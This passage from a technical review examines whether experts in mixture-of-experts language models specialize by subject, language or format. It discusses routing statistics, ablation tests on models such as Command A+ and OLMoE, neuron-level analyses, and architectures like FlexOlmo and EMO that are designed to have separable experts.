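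This test was fairly easy, since always answering "yes" would score 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used a harder one, with 15 passages that activated the expert and 85 that didn't, where always answering "yes" scores 0.26. Descriptions produced by Herbst and colleagues' method scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, while descriptions based on 45 separate features per expert scored 0.49 and 0.60, respectively. Passages that activate an expert strongly may all show the same one of its functions, so a description based on them can be correct but leave out most of what the expert does.

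Herbst and colleagues also grouped the model's vocabulary into clusters, varying the number from 10 to 5,000, and measured how much the words each expert promoted differed from its layer's average. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as evidence that these experts perform narrow tasks. But if the small clusters subdivide the larger ones, this measure can't fall as the number of clusters grows, so part of the increase comes from the finer clustering itself.

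The two teams may also be describing some of the same experts in different ways. For example, an expert that only closes brackets could seem to cover physics, statistics and economics if a sparse autoencoder has a separate feature for each subject. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by their content or by the processing they need. But it's hard to think of one task that would connect program instructions with spices.

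Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, made their experts so simple that each should have only one function. Each expert responds to a single direction in the hidden state and adds a single direction to it. Their models had 1,024 of these experts in each of eight layers, and they examined the ten words that each expert promoted most. About 15% were clear specialists, such as one for "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier" and another for European capitals. About 65% promoted a moderately mixed set. The rest mostly handled punctuation and other very common tokens, or turned one kind of word into another. The models were tiny, with at most 84 million weights. Still, if most experts are mixed even in this design, full-sized experts seem unlikely to be purer.

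### Why the answers differ

Experts may specialize most cleanly by human language. *OpenMoE* found relatively clear patterns for languages, and Lasy and colleagues cite newer work by Bandarkar and colleagues (2026), who found experts in some multilingual models that respond mainly to particular languages. As evidence of task specialists, they also cite Lasby and colleagues (2026), who removed half of a model's experts and kept most of its ability to write code.

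Lasy and colleagues reply that these results show an expert is used for a language or task, not that it is used for nothing else. Suppose Spanish makes up 2% of a model's text, and one expert receives 60% of the Spanish tokens and 10% of all the others. The expert would look specialized to someone who examined only Spanish text, but Spanish would make up only about 11% of the tokens it receives (0.012 / (0.012 + 0.098)). If an engineer removed the expert to get rid of the model's Spanish, most of the tokens affected would be in other languages.

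The choice of unit can change the answer in a similar way. Imagine a layer with three experts and two documents, in which half of the words are grammatical, like "the" and "of":

| | Contract | Recipe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert 1: grammatical words | 50% | 50% |
| Expert 2: legal and astronomical terms | 50% | 0% |
| Expert 3: food terms | 0% | 50% |

The same routing fits several descriptions, depending on how researchers analyze it. If they sort individual tokens into grammatical words and other words, they will find that expert 1 is a perfect specialist. If they look for experts that every document uses, they will call expert 1 a standing committee. If they compare the two documents, they will call expert 2 a legal specialist, and they won't discover that it also handles astronomy unless they include a text on that subject.

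Much of the disagreement in the literature seems to arise because researchers measured different things. Jiang and colleagues averaged over whole collections of documents, Wang, Xu and colleagues looked for experts common to many exam subjects, and Herbst and colleagues looked at the passages where one expert contributed most. Their results are compatible with each other, but they rule out the simple picture in which a model has one expert for biology and another for law, at least for the models tested.

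Combinations of experts may be more specialized than individual experts. OLMoE's router can choose eight of 64 experts in more than four billion ways, so a combination could identify a subject precisely even if each of its experts had many other uses. Lasy and colleagues suggest that combinations might be easier to interpret than individual experts. But a combination would be hard to remove cleanly, because removing its experts would also damage every other combination that uses any of them.

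### What a routing record can show

A routing record, which shows where tokens went, contains a lot of information about the text. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite security research that treats expert choices as a way private queries can leak. But the record does not show what the model's output depends on.

Herbst and colleagues point out that an expert the router selects may still add almost nothing. They therefore measure an expert's contribution as its routing share multiplied by the length of its output vector. An expert with a share of 0.9 and an output of length 0.1 contributes 0.09. Another with a share of 0.1 and an output of length 5 contributes 0.5, although it would look much less important judged by routing share alone.

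An expert that contributes a lot may still be unnecessary if other experts can supply the same thing. Experts that seem unnecessary on one kind of text may also matter on another. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b, chosen by how often the model used them on one short paragraph. The loss rose by less than 10% on prompts about four different topics, but it rose substantially when the text also included answers to the prompts. Someone who had recorded the routing only on prompts could have concluded that the other 20 experts were dispensable.

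Researchers have to intervene to find out what the output depends on. When Wang, Xu and colleagues blocked the standing committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the proportion of correct exam answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on the layer. In more than a third of cases the model gave no answer. These experts clearly matter, but the team did not compare them with equally busy experts outside the committee, so blocking any group that carries most of a layer's routing weight might do as much damage. It is also hard to infer what the experts do from such a general breakdown.

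Ternovtsii and Bilak had more selective results. When they blocked one geographic expert, the probability of geographic words fell by 23% on relevant prompts. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak comparison because the router would rarely have chosen a random expert out of 1,024 anyway. In a better test, they replaced the geographic expert's output with a different one, and the probability of geographic words fell by 46% while control prompts were unaffected. Blocking experts for numbers and for connecting words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely chose them on the test prompts.

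An engineer who wants to remove a capability can reasonably use a routing record to choose which experts to test. The test has to switch those experts off, measure the effect on many different tasks, and compare it with the effect of switching off other experts that are used equally often.

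## Switching off experts in Command A+

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, ran a test of this kind on Command A+, an open model from Cohere. The model has 218 billion weights and uses 25 billion of them for each token. Each layer has one shared expert and 128 ordinary experts, from which the router picks eight per token.

### Six families and a rule

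The team ran labelled text through the model and recorded the router's choices. For each of six categories, they listed the 16 experts with the highest lift, a measure of how much more the router uses an expert on that kind of text than on text in general. Three categories were capabilities (mathematics, code and general reasoning) and three were languages (Arabic, Chinese and Spanish). They call each list a family. They fixed all six families, and the job they expected each to have, before switching off any experts. Otherwise they could have found apparent modules just by ablating many groups and naming each one after whatever broke.

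To remove a family, they set its experts' router scores to minus infinity, so the router picked the next-best experts instead. The damage therefore measures what the other 112 experts could not compensate for.

Removing any 16 experts does some harm, so they also removed about ten random sets of 16 for comparison. Removing a family had to damage its own category by more than the random sets' average plus two standard deviations. The damage also had to be selective, meaning that the worst side effect was at most a third of the intended effect. They chose this somewhat arbitrary threshold of a third before seeing the results.

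They applied the rule in two ways. The lenient version uses the measured values. In the strict version, which uses 95% confidence intervals, the low end of the intended effect must exceed the effect of the random sets, and the high end of the worst side effect must be less than a third of that low end.

### What broke

The team measured the damage as a rise in loss, in nats. Each extra nat multiplies the model's perplexity by about 2.7.

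| Family removed | Rise in its own loss | Bar set by random sets | Worst side effect | A third of the rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.60 |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.43 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.21 |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.16 |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.12 |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | – |

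Switching off any family of experts except general reasoning damaged that family's own category more than switching off the random sets did. The harder condition was selectivity, which required the damage to other categories to be no more than a third of the damage to the family's own. Arabic passes comfortably, because the damage to English was 0.43 and the limit was 0.60, a third of 1.80. Spanish passes by 0.002 with unrounded numbers, because the damage to Arabic and the limit, a third of 1.29, both round to 0.43. Code fails by 0.009 before rounding, because the damage to mathematics was 0.17 and the limit was about 0.16, a third of 0.49.

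The Arabic, Spanish and mathematics families therefore pass the lenient rule, but only Arabic passes the strict one. Spanish fails because the low end of its interval is 1.23, and a third of that, 0.41, is already less than the measured side effect.

The Arabic result counts as a pass, but the intervention neither removed Arabic completely nor left English intact. Arabic perplexity rose from 8.2 to 49, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 49 equally likely tokens. That is a severe loss, but a model that knew no Arabic would be choosing among many thousands. English loss rose by 0.43 nats, which multiplies English perplexity by about 1.5. Because the rule is relative, a family with a large intended effect can also have a large side effect and still count as selective.

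### Why two verdicts change

Whether the mathematics family passes depends on the metric. The figures in the table are based on the model's loss on a correct answer that the experimenters supply. When the model had to solve problems itself, removing the mathematics family lowered its accuracy by 16 percentage points on a mathematics test and by 11 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The 11-point drop is well over a third of the 16-point drop, so the family clearly fails on this metric.

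Salomone and colleagues suggest that mathematics and general questions draw on the same reasoning, and that the overlap shows only when the model has to reason. Scoring a short answer that someone else wrote requires less reasoning. This explanation is plausible, but both tests were small. The mathematics test had 25 problems and the general test had 80, so the drops amount to four mathematics problems and about nine general questions.

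The result for code also depended on the metric. Removing the code family raised the loss by 1.29 on the text of coding problems and by 0.62 on mathematics, but the model solved as many of 60 coding problems as before. The code experts evidently help the model process code, but 60 problems are too few to tell whether it needs them to write code.

Whether the Spanish family counts as selective depends on the corpus. It was selective on passages from FLORES-200, a standard collection of translated text, but on Wikipedia articles, removing it also damaged Arabic, which put the Spanish family right at the threshold for selectivity. The Spanish and Arabic families share two of their 16 experts, but the team did not test whether those two caused the damage to Arabic.

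Spanish may instead have come close to failing because Arabic is fragile in this model, rather than because the Spanish experts help process Arabic. The bar for Arabic was 0.64, so removing 16 random experts can easily damage Arabic as much as removing the Spanish family did. The one-third rule does not subtract this general damage.

### How much the test can bear

The accuracy results come from single runs on small samples, and the threshold based on ten random sets is only rough. Compression is a smaller concern. The main experiments used a version of the model with expert weights stored in four bits, but the team repeated them at higher precision, and again only Arabic passed the strict rule. Spanish went from passing the lenient rule by 0.002 to failing it by 0.015.

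The table also covers only side effects within the same group of categories. The Arabic family's score includes damage to other languages, but not to code or mathematics.

The way the team built the families is a bigger problem. They seem to have defined each family as 16 expert numbers and masked the same numbers in every layer, but the same number refers to unrelated experts in different layers. If Command A+ handles code with differently numbered experts in different layers, a single list of 16 numbers would miss many of them and include others that do unrelated work. The test could then show poor selectivity even if every layer had a good code expert.

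To check that their method can find structure, the team ran it on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where earlier researchers had reported separate experts for languages and tasks. The lists of top experts for different languages had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.19 between languages and tasks. In Command A+ the corresponding figures were 0.49 and 0.40. These overlaps in routing show that the first half of the method can find groups of experts, but not that the ablation half would recognize a selective module. The team also used no negative control, such as a model known to have no modules, so nobody knows how often the method would find one by mistake.

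Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic separates well because it has its own script and vocabulary, while capabilities share machinery. But Chinese also has its own script, and it failed by a wide margin. They acknowledge that they can't say what makes Arabic special, and they make no claim about how common such modules are in other models. They also didn't test any safety-related family, the kind a developer would most want to remove.

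### Can routing predict the damage?

Ablation takes a lot of compute, so engineers who shrink models often use routing statistics to decide which experts to delete. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether four such statistics predict what an expert does for a given token. The statistics were how often the router uses the expert, the expert's average routing share when in use, the average size of its activations, and how much its activations vary.

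They took 200 tokens in each of five layers of three models: OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. For each token, they ranked the active experts by one statistic, then measured how the loss changed when they removed only the top expert and when they removed only the bottom one. If the statistic is a good measure of an expert's importance, removing the top expert should usually raise the loss more.

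In all 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model, the average difference was less than 0.23 standard deviations, and no combination passed both significance tests after correction for the number of comparisons. The one reported exception was a fifth measure, the routing share for the particular token, which had an effect of 0.231 in the last layer of OLMoE.

The OLMoE exception looks unreliable. They had dismissed an effect of 0.222 in Qwen because it failed the second of the two tests, but the OLMoE result also fails that test, with a p-value of 0.019 against a corrected threshold of 0.01. It would be safer to conclude that any effects are small and that 200 tokens are too few to measure them precisely.

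A second experiment suggests why the choice of statistic hardly matters. Engmann and colleagues removed up to seven of the eight active experts in six layers of OLMoE. In the five early and middle layers, the average loss rose by at most 0.083 nats. If removing nearly any expert does so little harm, nearly any method of choosing which ones to remove will seem to work. In the last layer the average loss rose by 0.431 nats, but the median rise was still below 0.02, so the damage fell on a minority of tokens and would not show up in a check of typical ones.

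These results cover only one layer at a time and only experts that the router had already chosen for the token, so they don't show that routing is uninformative in general. In Command A+, the team chose the families by routing alone, and switching off five of the six damaged the predicted category more than switching off random sets did. The results probably differ because lift compares one kind of text with others, while the statistics in this audit average over all text. Lift predicted which category would be damaged, but not whether the damage would be limited to that category.

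Heavy use across every kind of text was also a poor guide to an expert's importance. Masking up to 32 of the most widely shared experts in Command A+ lowered its MMLU-Pro score by only about 11 points, a much milder effect than the collapse Wang, Xu and colleagues saw when they blocked the standing committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

Herbst and colleagues, who defend the single expert as a unit of analysis, ran a small causal test on 30 experts in OLMoE. They used each expert's description to write prompts and to predict a word that the expert should promote. In most cases the expert was the largest contributor to that word or among the top eight. But only eight experts per layer are active, so any active expert that promotes the word at all will be in the top eight. On prompts written for other experts, the router did not select the expert 80% of the time. This is good evidence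 that the router responds to context, but it doesn't show what would happen without the expert, because the researchers didn't switch any off.

### Specialization inside the experts

Each expert contains hundreds or thousands of neurons, and specialization might follow groups of neurons instead of whole experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for such groups in six models. They scored each neuron's importance to a kind of text as

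I = √(Σₜ [p(t)a(t)]²) · ‖w‖,

where p(t) is the routing share of the neuron's expert for token t (zero if the router did not choose it), a(t) is the neuron's activation, and w is the vector of weights through which it affects the expert's output. A neuron scores highly if it responds strongly, has large output weights, and belongs to an expert that the router uses.

The researchers split each of nine groups of text, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, into two halves. For each half, they listed the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer. Lists from the same group shared 58% to 74% of their neurons, while lists from different groups shared 15% to 24%. Lists chosen at random would share about 6%.

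Part of this overlap could arise because the router sends similar texts to the same experts. To check, Zhou and colleagues made random lists with the same number of neurons from each expert. The real lists overlapped by 22 to 40 percentage points more than the random ones. Texts on the same subject evidently use the same neurons within an expert, as well as the same experts.

About 13% to 23% of a layer's experts held 66% to 83% of the specialized neurons, those that appeared on only one group's list, but these experts also held neurons for other subjects. This helps reconcile the conflicting reports about routing, because the router can send mathematics text to certain experts more often even though none of them is devoted to mathematics alone.

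During parts of OLMoE's training, the ranking of neurons by importance also changed considerably even though no more than 5% of the routing load moved between experts. Someone who labelled an expert partway through training could later find that the router still used it just as often, but that different neurons inside it had become important.

Zhou and colleagues then ablated the top 10% of neurons for each group of text. Without the code neurons, all six models scored 0.4% or less on two programming tests. One of them, Qwen3, had scored 87% and 88% before the ablation. Removing either set of mathematics neurons reduced scores on a school mathematics test to about 1% or less. Removing a random 10% never lowered a score by more than 16 points, so the drops depended largely on which neurons were removed.

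This shows that the models need those neurons, but not that the neurons are selective, because the team tested each damaged model only on the subject whose neurons they had removed. A model that could no longer write a coherent sentence would also score zero on programming. The damage may have been wider, because each set included neurons that the model also uses for other subjects. In the smaller sets, only 28% to 40% of the neurons were exclusive to one group of text.

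The sets also depended on the format of the text, so some apparent specialization in a subject is specialization in a format. Sets from multiple-choice and free-form texts on the same subject shared only 35% of their neurons on average. Qwen3.5's score on a Chinese multiple-choice exam fell from 84% to 37% when the team removed the neurons for Chinese multiple-choice questions, but only to 77% when they removed the neurons for ordinary Chinese text.

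### A modular architecture in ordinary models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) did measure side effects in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, which have ordinary feed-forward layers instead of experts. Their 46 tasks fall into four domains: language, formal reasoning (which includes arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

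Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". For each neuron, they calculated

(activation on the first prompt − activation on the second) × gradient,

where the gradient says how strongly the neuron's activation affects the model's preference for the right answer. A high score means that the neuron registers the difference between the prompts and that the answer depends on it. They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, gave those neurons the activations they would have had on the other prompt of the pair, and measured accuracy on the remaining tasks.

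Switching off the neurons associated with one domain lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points on tasks in that domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. Language neurons were the most selective, with a drop of 20.4 points on language tasks and less than 0.5 points on other tasks. For social reasoning, the drops were 7.9 and 2.0 points, and the difference was not statistically significant.

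Tasks in one domain often share vocabulary and templates, which might explain part of the pattern. Han and colleagues repeated the neuron overlap analysis on GPT-2, a small early model that fails almost all the reasoning tasks. The overlap separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but did not separate those three from each other. Prompt similarity also reproduced the four domains less well than neuron overlap did. These are sensible controls, though GPT-2 differs from the large models in much more than its ability to reason.

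On average, all four domains would satisfy the one-third rule from the Command A+ study. But that rule uses the worst side effect, and an average over dozens of tasks can hide a bad one. Selectivity also depends on how many neurons the experimenter removes, as results from one of the six models, Qwen2.5-32B, show:

| Neurons ablated | Drop in same domain (points) | Drop in other domains (points) | Side effect ÷ intended effect |
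| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 0.21 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 0.39 |

At 5%, even the average side effect is more than a third of the intended effect. The families in Command A+ contained 12.5% of the ordinary experts. The units differ, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but a group that large would probably look entangled even in a model with a small, clean core for each skill.

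The size of the drops also depends heavily on the method. Activations from the other prompt push the model toward a wrong answer. When Han and colleagues instead used the neurons' average activations in the same model, the drop within formal reasoning shrank from 32.9 to 8.0 points, and within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. The pattern across domains remained, but the model could still do most of the tasks without the 0.1% of neurons.

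Salomone and colleagues tested whether large groups of whole experts, chosen by routing, do only one job, and mostly found that they don't. Han and colleagues found that tiny groups of neurons, chosen for their effect on the answer, mainly affect one broad domain. Both findings can be true if specialization is real but doesn't follow the boundaries the designers drew. For an engineer who wants to remove a skill, switching off the smallest groups is selective but leaves most of the skill in place, while switching off larger groups removes more of it but also damages other skills.

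It would be better to compare neurons and experts within the same model. Zhou and colleagues have already found neuron sets in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the positive control for the Command A+ study. Somebody could remove the code neurons from one copy of that model and the code experts from another, then test both copies on every other subject to see which removal did less harm for the same loss of coding ability.

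## Language models built to have specialist experts

Nobody decided in advance what each expert in Command A+ would do. Other developers have tried to give experts intended specialties, and their methods differ mainly in how much joint training they allow. Some make the specialists first and then train the assembled model end to end, while others never train the specialists together. A more recent design trains everything jointly from the start but limits which experts can process a given document.

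### Four experts modelled on the brain

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) gave small language models four experts per layer, each named after a network of regions in the human brain. The language expert handles wording, the logic expert handles demanding reasoning, and the social expert handles other people's beliefs and feelings. The world expert corresponds to a network involved in memory and in following events over time.

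One approach was to start from trained models with about a billion weights and copy every layer four times, including the attention layers, which experts in most mixture-of-experts models share. A router sends each token to one copy. The copies are identical at first, so any difference between them must come from training.

To tell the experts apart, the team collected problems from 19 reasoning datasets and had one OpenAI model, o1, write step-by-step solutions. Another, GPT-4o, then assigned each sentence of each solution to one of the four experts. A solution can therefore pass from the world expert, for a sentence that restates the facts, to the logic expert for the calculation. The resulting seed dataset has only 3,055 examples. Training has three stages:

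1. The experts train on the seed data, with GPT-4o's labels determining which expert processes each token.
2. The experts stay frozen while the router trains on the same data.
3. All the weights train together on 939,000 examples of instructions and responses.

The last stage trains the model only to predict the next token, so the loss has no term that rewards experts for staying specialized. AlKhamissi and colleagues nevertheless report that the specialization was "largely preserved" and that the use of each expert stayed consistent throughout the stage. Afterwards, the router sent most tokens in mathematics problems to the logic expert and most tokens in a test of empathy to the social expert. School word problems used both the logic and the world experts. The first few layers sent most tokens to the language expert, whatever the subject.

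The routing probably helped to preserve the roles. Only the chosen expert learns from a token, so an expert that is best at arithmetic keeps getting more arithmetic. The same feedback causes collapse in other networks, but here it started from a division of labour that people had chosen. The last stage was also short compared with a language model's original training, and much longer joint training might have had a different result.

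### What removing an expert did

When AlKhamissi and colleagues removed the logic expert, accuracy fell substantially on two mathematics tests, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Removing the social expert slightly improved accuracy on these tests. However, removing the world expert also hurt performance on the social tasks in one collection of reasoning problems, and removing the language expert usually reduced accuracy to chance on every test. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), the final version of the study, reports the same pattern for the mathematics tests in models with one and three billion weights.

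The 2025 version also measured what happened when the team removed whichever expert seemed least relevant to each test:

| Version | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, average of six tests | OLMo, GSM8K | OLMo, average of six tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No experts | 35.7 | 35.8 | 44.1 | 37.7 |
| Seed sentences assigned to experts at random | 28.7 | 33.6 | 44.0 | 37.6 |
| Seed sentences assigned by job | 34.7 | 36.3 | 45.5 | 38.7 |
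| The same, without the least relevant expert | 39.0 | 37.4 | 47.6 | 39.2 |

The random assignment is a good control because that model had the same architecture and training data. The labels on 3,055 examples still made a difference of 1.1 to 2.7 points on average after training on 939,000 unlabelled examples. Removing an expert also raised the Llama model's GSM8K score by 4.3 points, so the router had apparently been sending some tokens to an expert that handled them badly.

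The team also applied localizers, tests that neuroscientists use to find brain regions that respond more to one kind of stimulus than another. The language localizer mostly picked out units in the language expert, and the demanding-reasoning localizer mostly picked out units in the logic expert. The social reasoning localizer did not pick out the social expert in the 2025 models, possibly because it used only ten pairs of stimuli.

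On this evidence, the logic expert still specialized in logic after joint training. The language expert is harder to classify. It may well specialize in language, but every task needs language, so removing it breaks the rest of the model.

### A code expert that stopped working

*Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project, gave its experts far more separate training but got a less stable division of labour. It used three copies of the seven-billion-weight Llama 2 model, one trained further on 201 billion tokens of mathematical text, one on 210 billion tokens of code and one on 42 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The original model served as a fourth, general expert.

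| Model before assembly | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 14.7 | 12.8 | 58.5 |
| Mathematics | 39.5 | 25.0 | 37.1 |
| Code | 12.0 | 31.7 | 29.9 |
| Wikipedia | 11.7 | 11.0 | 57.2 |

To assemble them, the team used the four models' feed-forward networks as the experts in each layer and averaged all the other weights, including attention. They added a new router that picks two experts per token, and then trained the whole model on a mixture of all the data. In a set of short runs, they compared joint training with and without a load-balancing loss, and also tried freezing the experts:

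| Joint training for 10 billion tokens | GSM8K | HumanEval | Average of five tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With load balancing | 29.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 |
| Without load balancing | 34.6 | 19.5 | 34.6 |
| Without load balancing, experts frozen | 34.8 | 18.3 | 34.7 |

The averages are almost identical, but the models used their experts very differently. Without load balancing, the router used the mathematics expert heavily for every kind of task and stopped using the code expert altogether. With load balancing, the code expert became the most-used expert for both code and mathematics. School word problems went mostly to the code and general experts, while harder mathematics made more use of the mathematics expert. The Wikipedia expert still handled factual questions. Sukhbaatar and colleagues conclude that the specialization "partially remains".

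Freezing the first of the two multipliers preserved its function because all of its output went to the second. Freezing an expert preserves its weights, but its function also depends on what the router sends it. The frozen code expert retained what it had learned from 210 billion tokens, yet the model's programming score was slightly lower than when the experts could change, presumably because the router made little use of the code expert in this run too. Confirming that the expert's weights had not changed would not have shown whether the system used them. The team did not report a run that combined frozen experts with load balancing, which might have preserved the weights and kept them in use.

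They also tried splitting up the specialists. Each new expert received a quarter of every specialist's feed-forward network, so any two experts together contained only half of each specialist. The average score fell from 34.7 to 22.2. The neurons within a specialist evidently depend on each other, even though whole specialists can work side by side.

Better test scores give developers a reason to accept some disruption of the specialists' roles. After the full 80 billion tokens of joint training, the assembled model averaged 47.9 across five groups of tests. The same specialists without joint training, combined by choosing the two best suited to each input, averaged 43.4. A single ordinary model trained on the same data averaged 44.5.

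### Experts that never train together

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained the specialist experts separately in FlexOlmo, a model it introduced in 2025. According to Ai2's *Train separately, merge together* (2026), each expert trains in its own run alongside frozen layers copied from a shared base model. The developers then merge the experts into one mixture-of-experts model. An expert can adapt to the shared layers but not to the other experts, which are absent from its training run. The shared layers work like the frozen heads that Gygli and colleagues used to make separately trained image networks compatible. In principle, a developer can delete one expert without removing anything the others learned to use.

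The method worked for pretraining, where a model mostly acquires knowledge, but not for the later training that teaches it how to behave. When Ai2 tried reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the reward did not rise at all while the shared layers stayed frozen. Branch-Adapt-Route, which Ai2 released in April 2026, therefore unfreezes more of the model at each stage:

| Stage of an expert's training | Shared layers that can change |
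| --- | --- |
| Further training on text from the domain | None |
| Fine-tuning on example responses | The layers that convert tokens to vectors and vectors to tokens |
| Reinforcement learning | All, including attention |

Unfreezing shared layers matters most when a domain introduces new tokens. A tool-use expert has to write calls to other software in a special format. It scored 20.3 on a test of these calls with the shared layers frozen and 46.4 with the input and output layers unfrozen.

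In each run, the new expert trains beside a frozen "anchor" expert that holds the base model's feed-forward weights. After all the runs, the developers average the shared layers that have diverged. They then train only the router, using 5% of the example responses. Ai2 reports that the averaging caused little or no measurable loss.

The test model had experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, plus the anchor. It averaged 49.1 across seven categories of tests. Retraining a single model on all the post-training data gave 47.8, and retraining it from an earlier point, with the domain text included, gave 50.5. The model with separate experts therefore scored 1.4 points below the best joint alternative. Branch-Train-MiX scored 46.7 with the same data for each domain. Ai2 attributes this lower score to the Branch-Train-MiX experts having diverged more from one another, because they trained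 without shared layers.

### Upgrading and removing an expert

Separating the experts greatly reduces the training needed for upgrades. Ai2 replaced the code expert with one trained on better data and with reinforcement learning, which raised the combined model's code score by 16.5 points. Adding reinforcement learning to the mathematics expert raised the mathematics score by 13 points. Both times, the other scores hardly changed, and only the new expert and the router needed training. Upgrading four domains once each therefore takes four single-domain training runs. A developer with a single model would have to retrain on all four domains for each upgrade, for a total of sixteen single-domain runs.

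But the separation is incomplete. Reinforcement learning on mathematics changes the attention layers, and averaging carries part of that change into layers that every expert uses. Replacing the mathematics expert presumably changes the average too. The other scores stayed the same, which is encouraging, but the design doesn't guarantee this.

Ai2's results provide less evidence about the effect of removing experts. The model was about as good at mathematics and code before the developers added experts for tool use and safety as it was afterward. Ai2 also found that using four of the five experts for each token worked nearly as well as using all five, but this differs from deleting an expert because the router can leave out a different one for each token.

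Neither result shows how much ability at tool use would remain if someone deleted the expert for it. Some probably would, since part of the training went into the shared layers. The experts also aren't narrow, because Ai2 trained each one on general examples as well as those from its own domain. Experts trained only on their domain became much worse at following instructions and lost general knowledge. Including general examples is sensible for a developer who wants to improve one skill at a time, but it doesn't produce a mathematics expert that can do only mathematics.

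### One pool of experts per document

Branch-Train-MiX and FlexOlmo require someone to divide the training data into domains. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) use only the boundaries between documents. They assume the tokens in a document usually belong to the same domain, and restrict all of them to a shared pool of experts, which can differ between documents.

Suppose a document has T tokens, and the router gives expert i the probability pₜ(i) for token t. The pool D contains the d experts with the highest average probability over the whole document:

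D = the d experts with the largest (1/T) Σₜ pₜ(i).

The router then sets the probability of every expert outside the pool to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1:

p̂ₜ(i) = pₜ(i) / Σⱼ pₜ(j), with j running over the experts in D.

Each token goes to the k experts with the highest rescaled probabilities. For example, take a document with three tokens, a layer with four experts, a pool of two and one expert per token:

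| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Token 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Token 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The document's pool contains experts A and B. An ordinary router would send token 3 to expert C, but C is outside the pool. The rescaled probabilities for token 3 are 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, so the token goes to A. Expert A then learns to process a token that C would otherwise have taken, and C learns nothing from this document. Over many documents, experts that often share a pool should learn to handle whole documents together.

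A smaller pool makes the constraint stronger. If d equals k, every token in the document must use the same experts. If d equals the number of experts, the constraint disappears and the model is an ordinary mixture of experts.

### Balancing and pool size

Load balancing within a small batch would conflict with the pools, so Wang, Bhagia and Min balance the experts across many documents, using the combined counts that Qiu and colleagues had proposed. Training was unstable with the usual small-batch balancing.

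Training with a fixed pool size caused another problem. A model trained with pools of 32 experts scored 36.6 on MMLU with 32 experts available, but only 33.6 with all 128. It had adapted to one pool size and could not make good use of the extra experts. The team therefore chose a random pool size for each document, from eight experts to all 128. The resulting model scored 37.0 with 32 experts and 38.1 with 128.

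Those tests used models trained on 130 billion tokens. The main EMO model has 14 billion weights and uses one billion of them for each token. Each layer has 128 experts, one of which is shared by all tokens. The team trained the model on a trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more in a final phase called annealing, in which the training steps gradually get smaller. For comparison, they trained a standard mixture of experts with the same architecture on the same data.

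### Running a model on a quarter of its experts

Wang, Bhagia and Min extract a subset of experts for a domain such as biology or law by running a few questions from that domain through the model and ranking the experts in each layer by average routing probability. They keep the highest-ranked experts and delete the rest. A single prompt containing several worked examples was enough to choose a good subset.

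EMO lost about one percentage point on average when it kept 25% of its experts and about three when it kept 12.5%, while the standard model lost more than 10 and about 15. A more elaborate method of choosing experts helped the standard model somewhat when it kept a large subset, but accuracy still fell sharply with small ones. Fine-tuning the subsets did not close the gap. The EMO subsets also matched or beat models of the same size trained from scratch, in a comparison using 130 billion training tokens.

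These losses are a little larger than they look, because MMLU questions have four possible answers and guessing scores 25%. The full EMO model scores 42.8%, 17.8 points above guessing. With an eighth of its experts it scores 39.9%, losing about a sixth of that margin. The results on school mathematics are even harder to interpret, because the full model solves only 12% of the problems.

The averages also leave out the "other" category in MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, which collects questions that fit nowhere else. On these questions, the EMO subsets did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch. Wang, Bhagia and Min say they left the category out because it is not a specific domain, which seems fair. They also take the poor results as evidence that EMO's abilities are localized, since a small group of experts should not be able to cover such a mix of subjects.

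Analyses of the routing support this. Grouping tokens by the experts they used produced groups in EMO that corresponded to subjects such as health, US politics and film reviews, while the standard model's groups corresponded to prepositions, proper names and definite articles. Some difference was to be expected, because the training rule directly encourages consistent routing within a document. But the rule does not specify which documents should share experts, and EMO gave related subjects similar experts without any subject labels.

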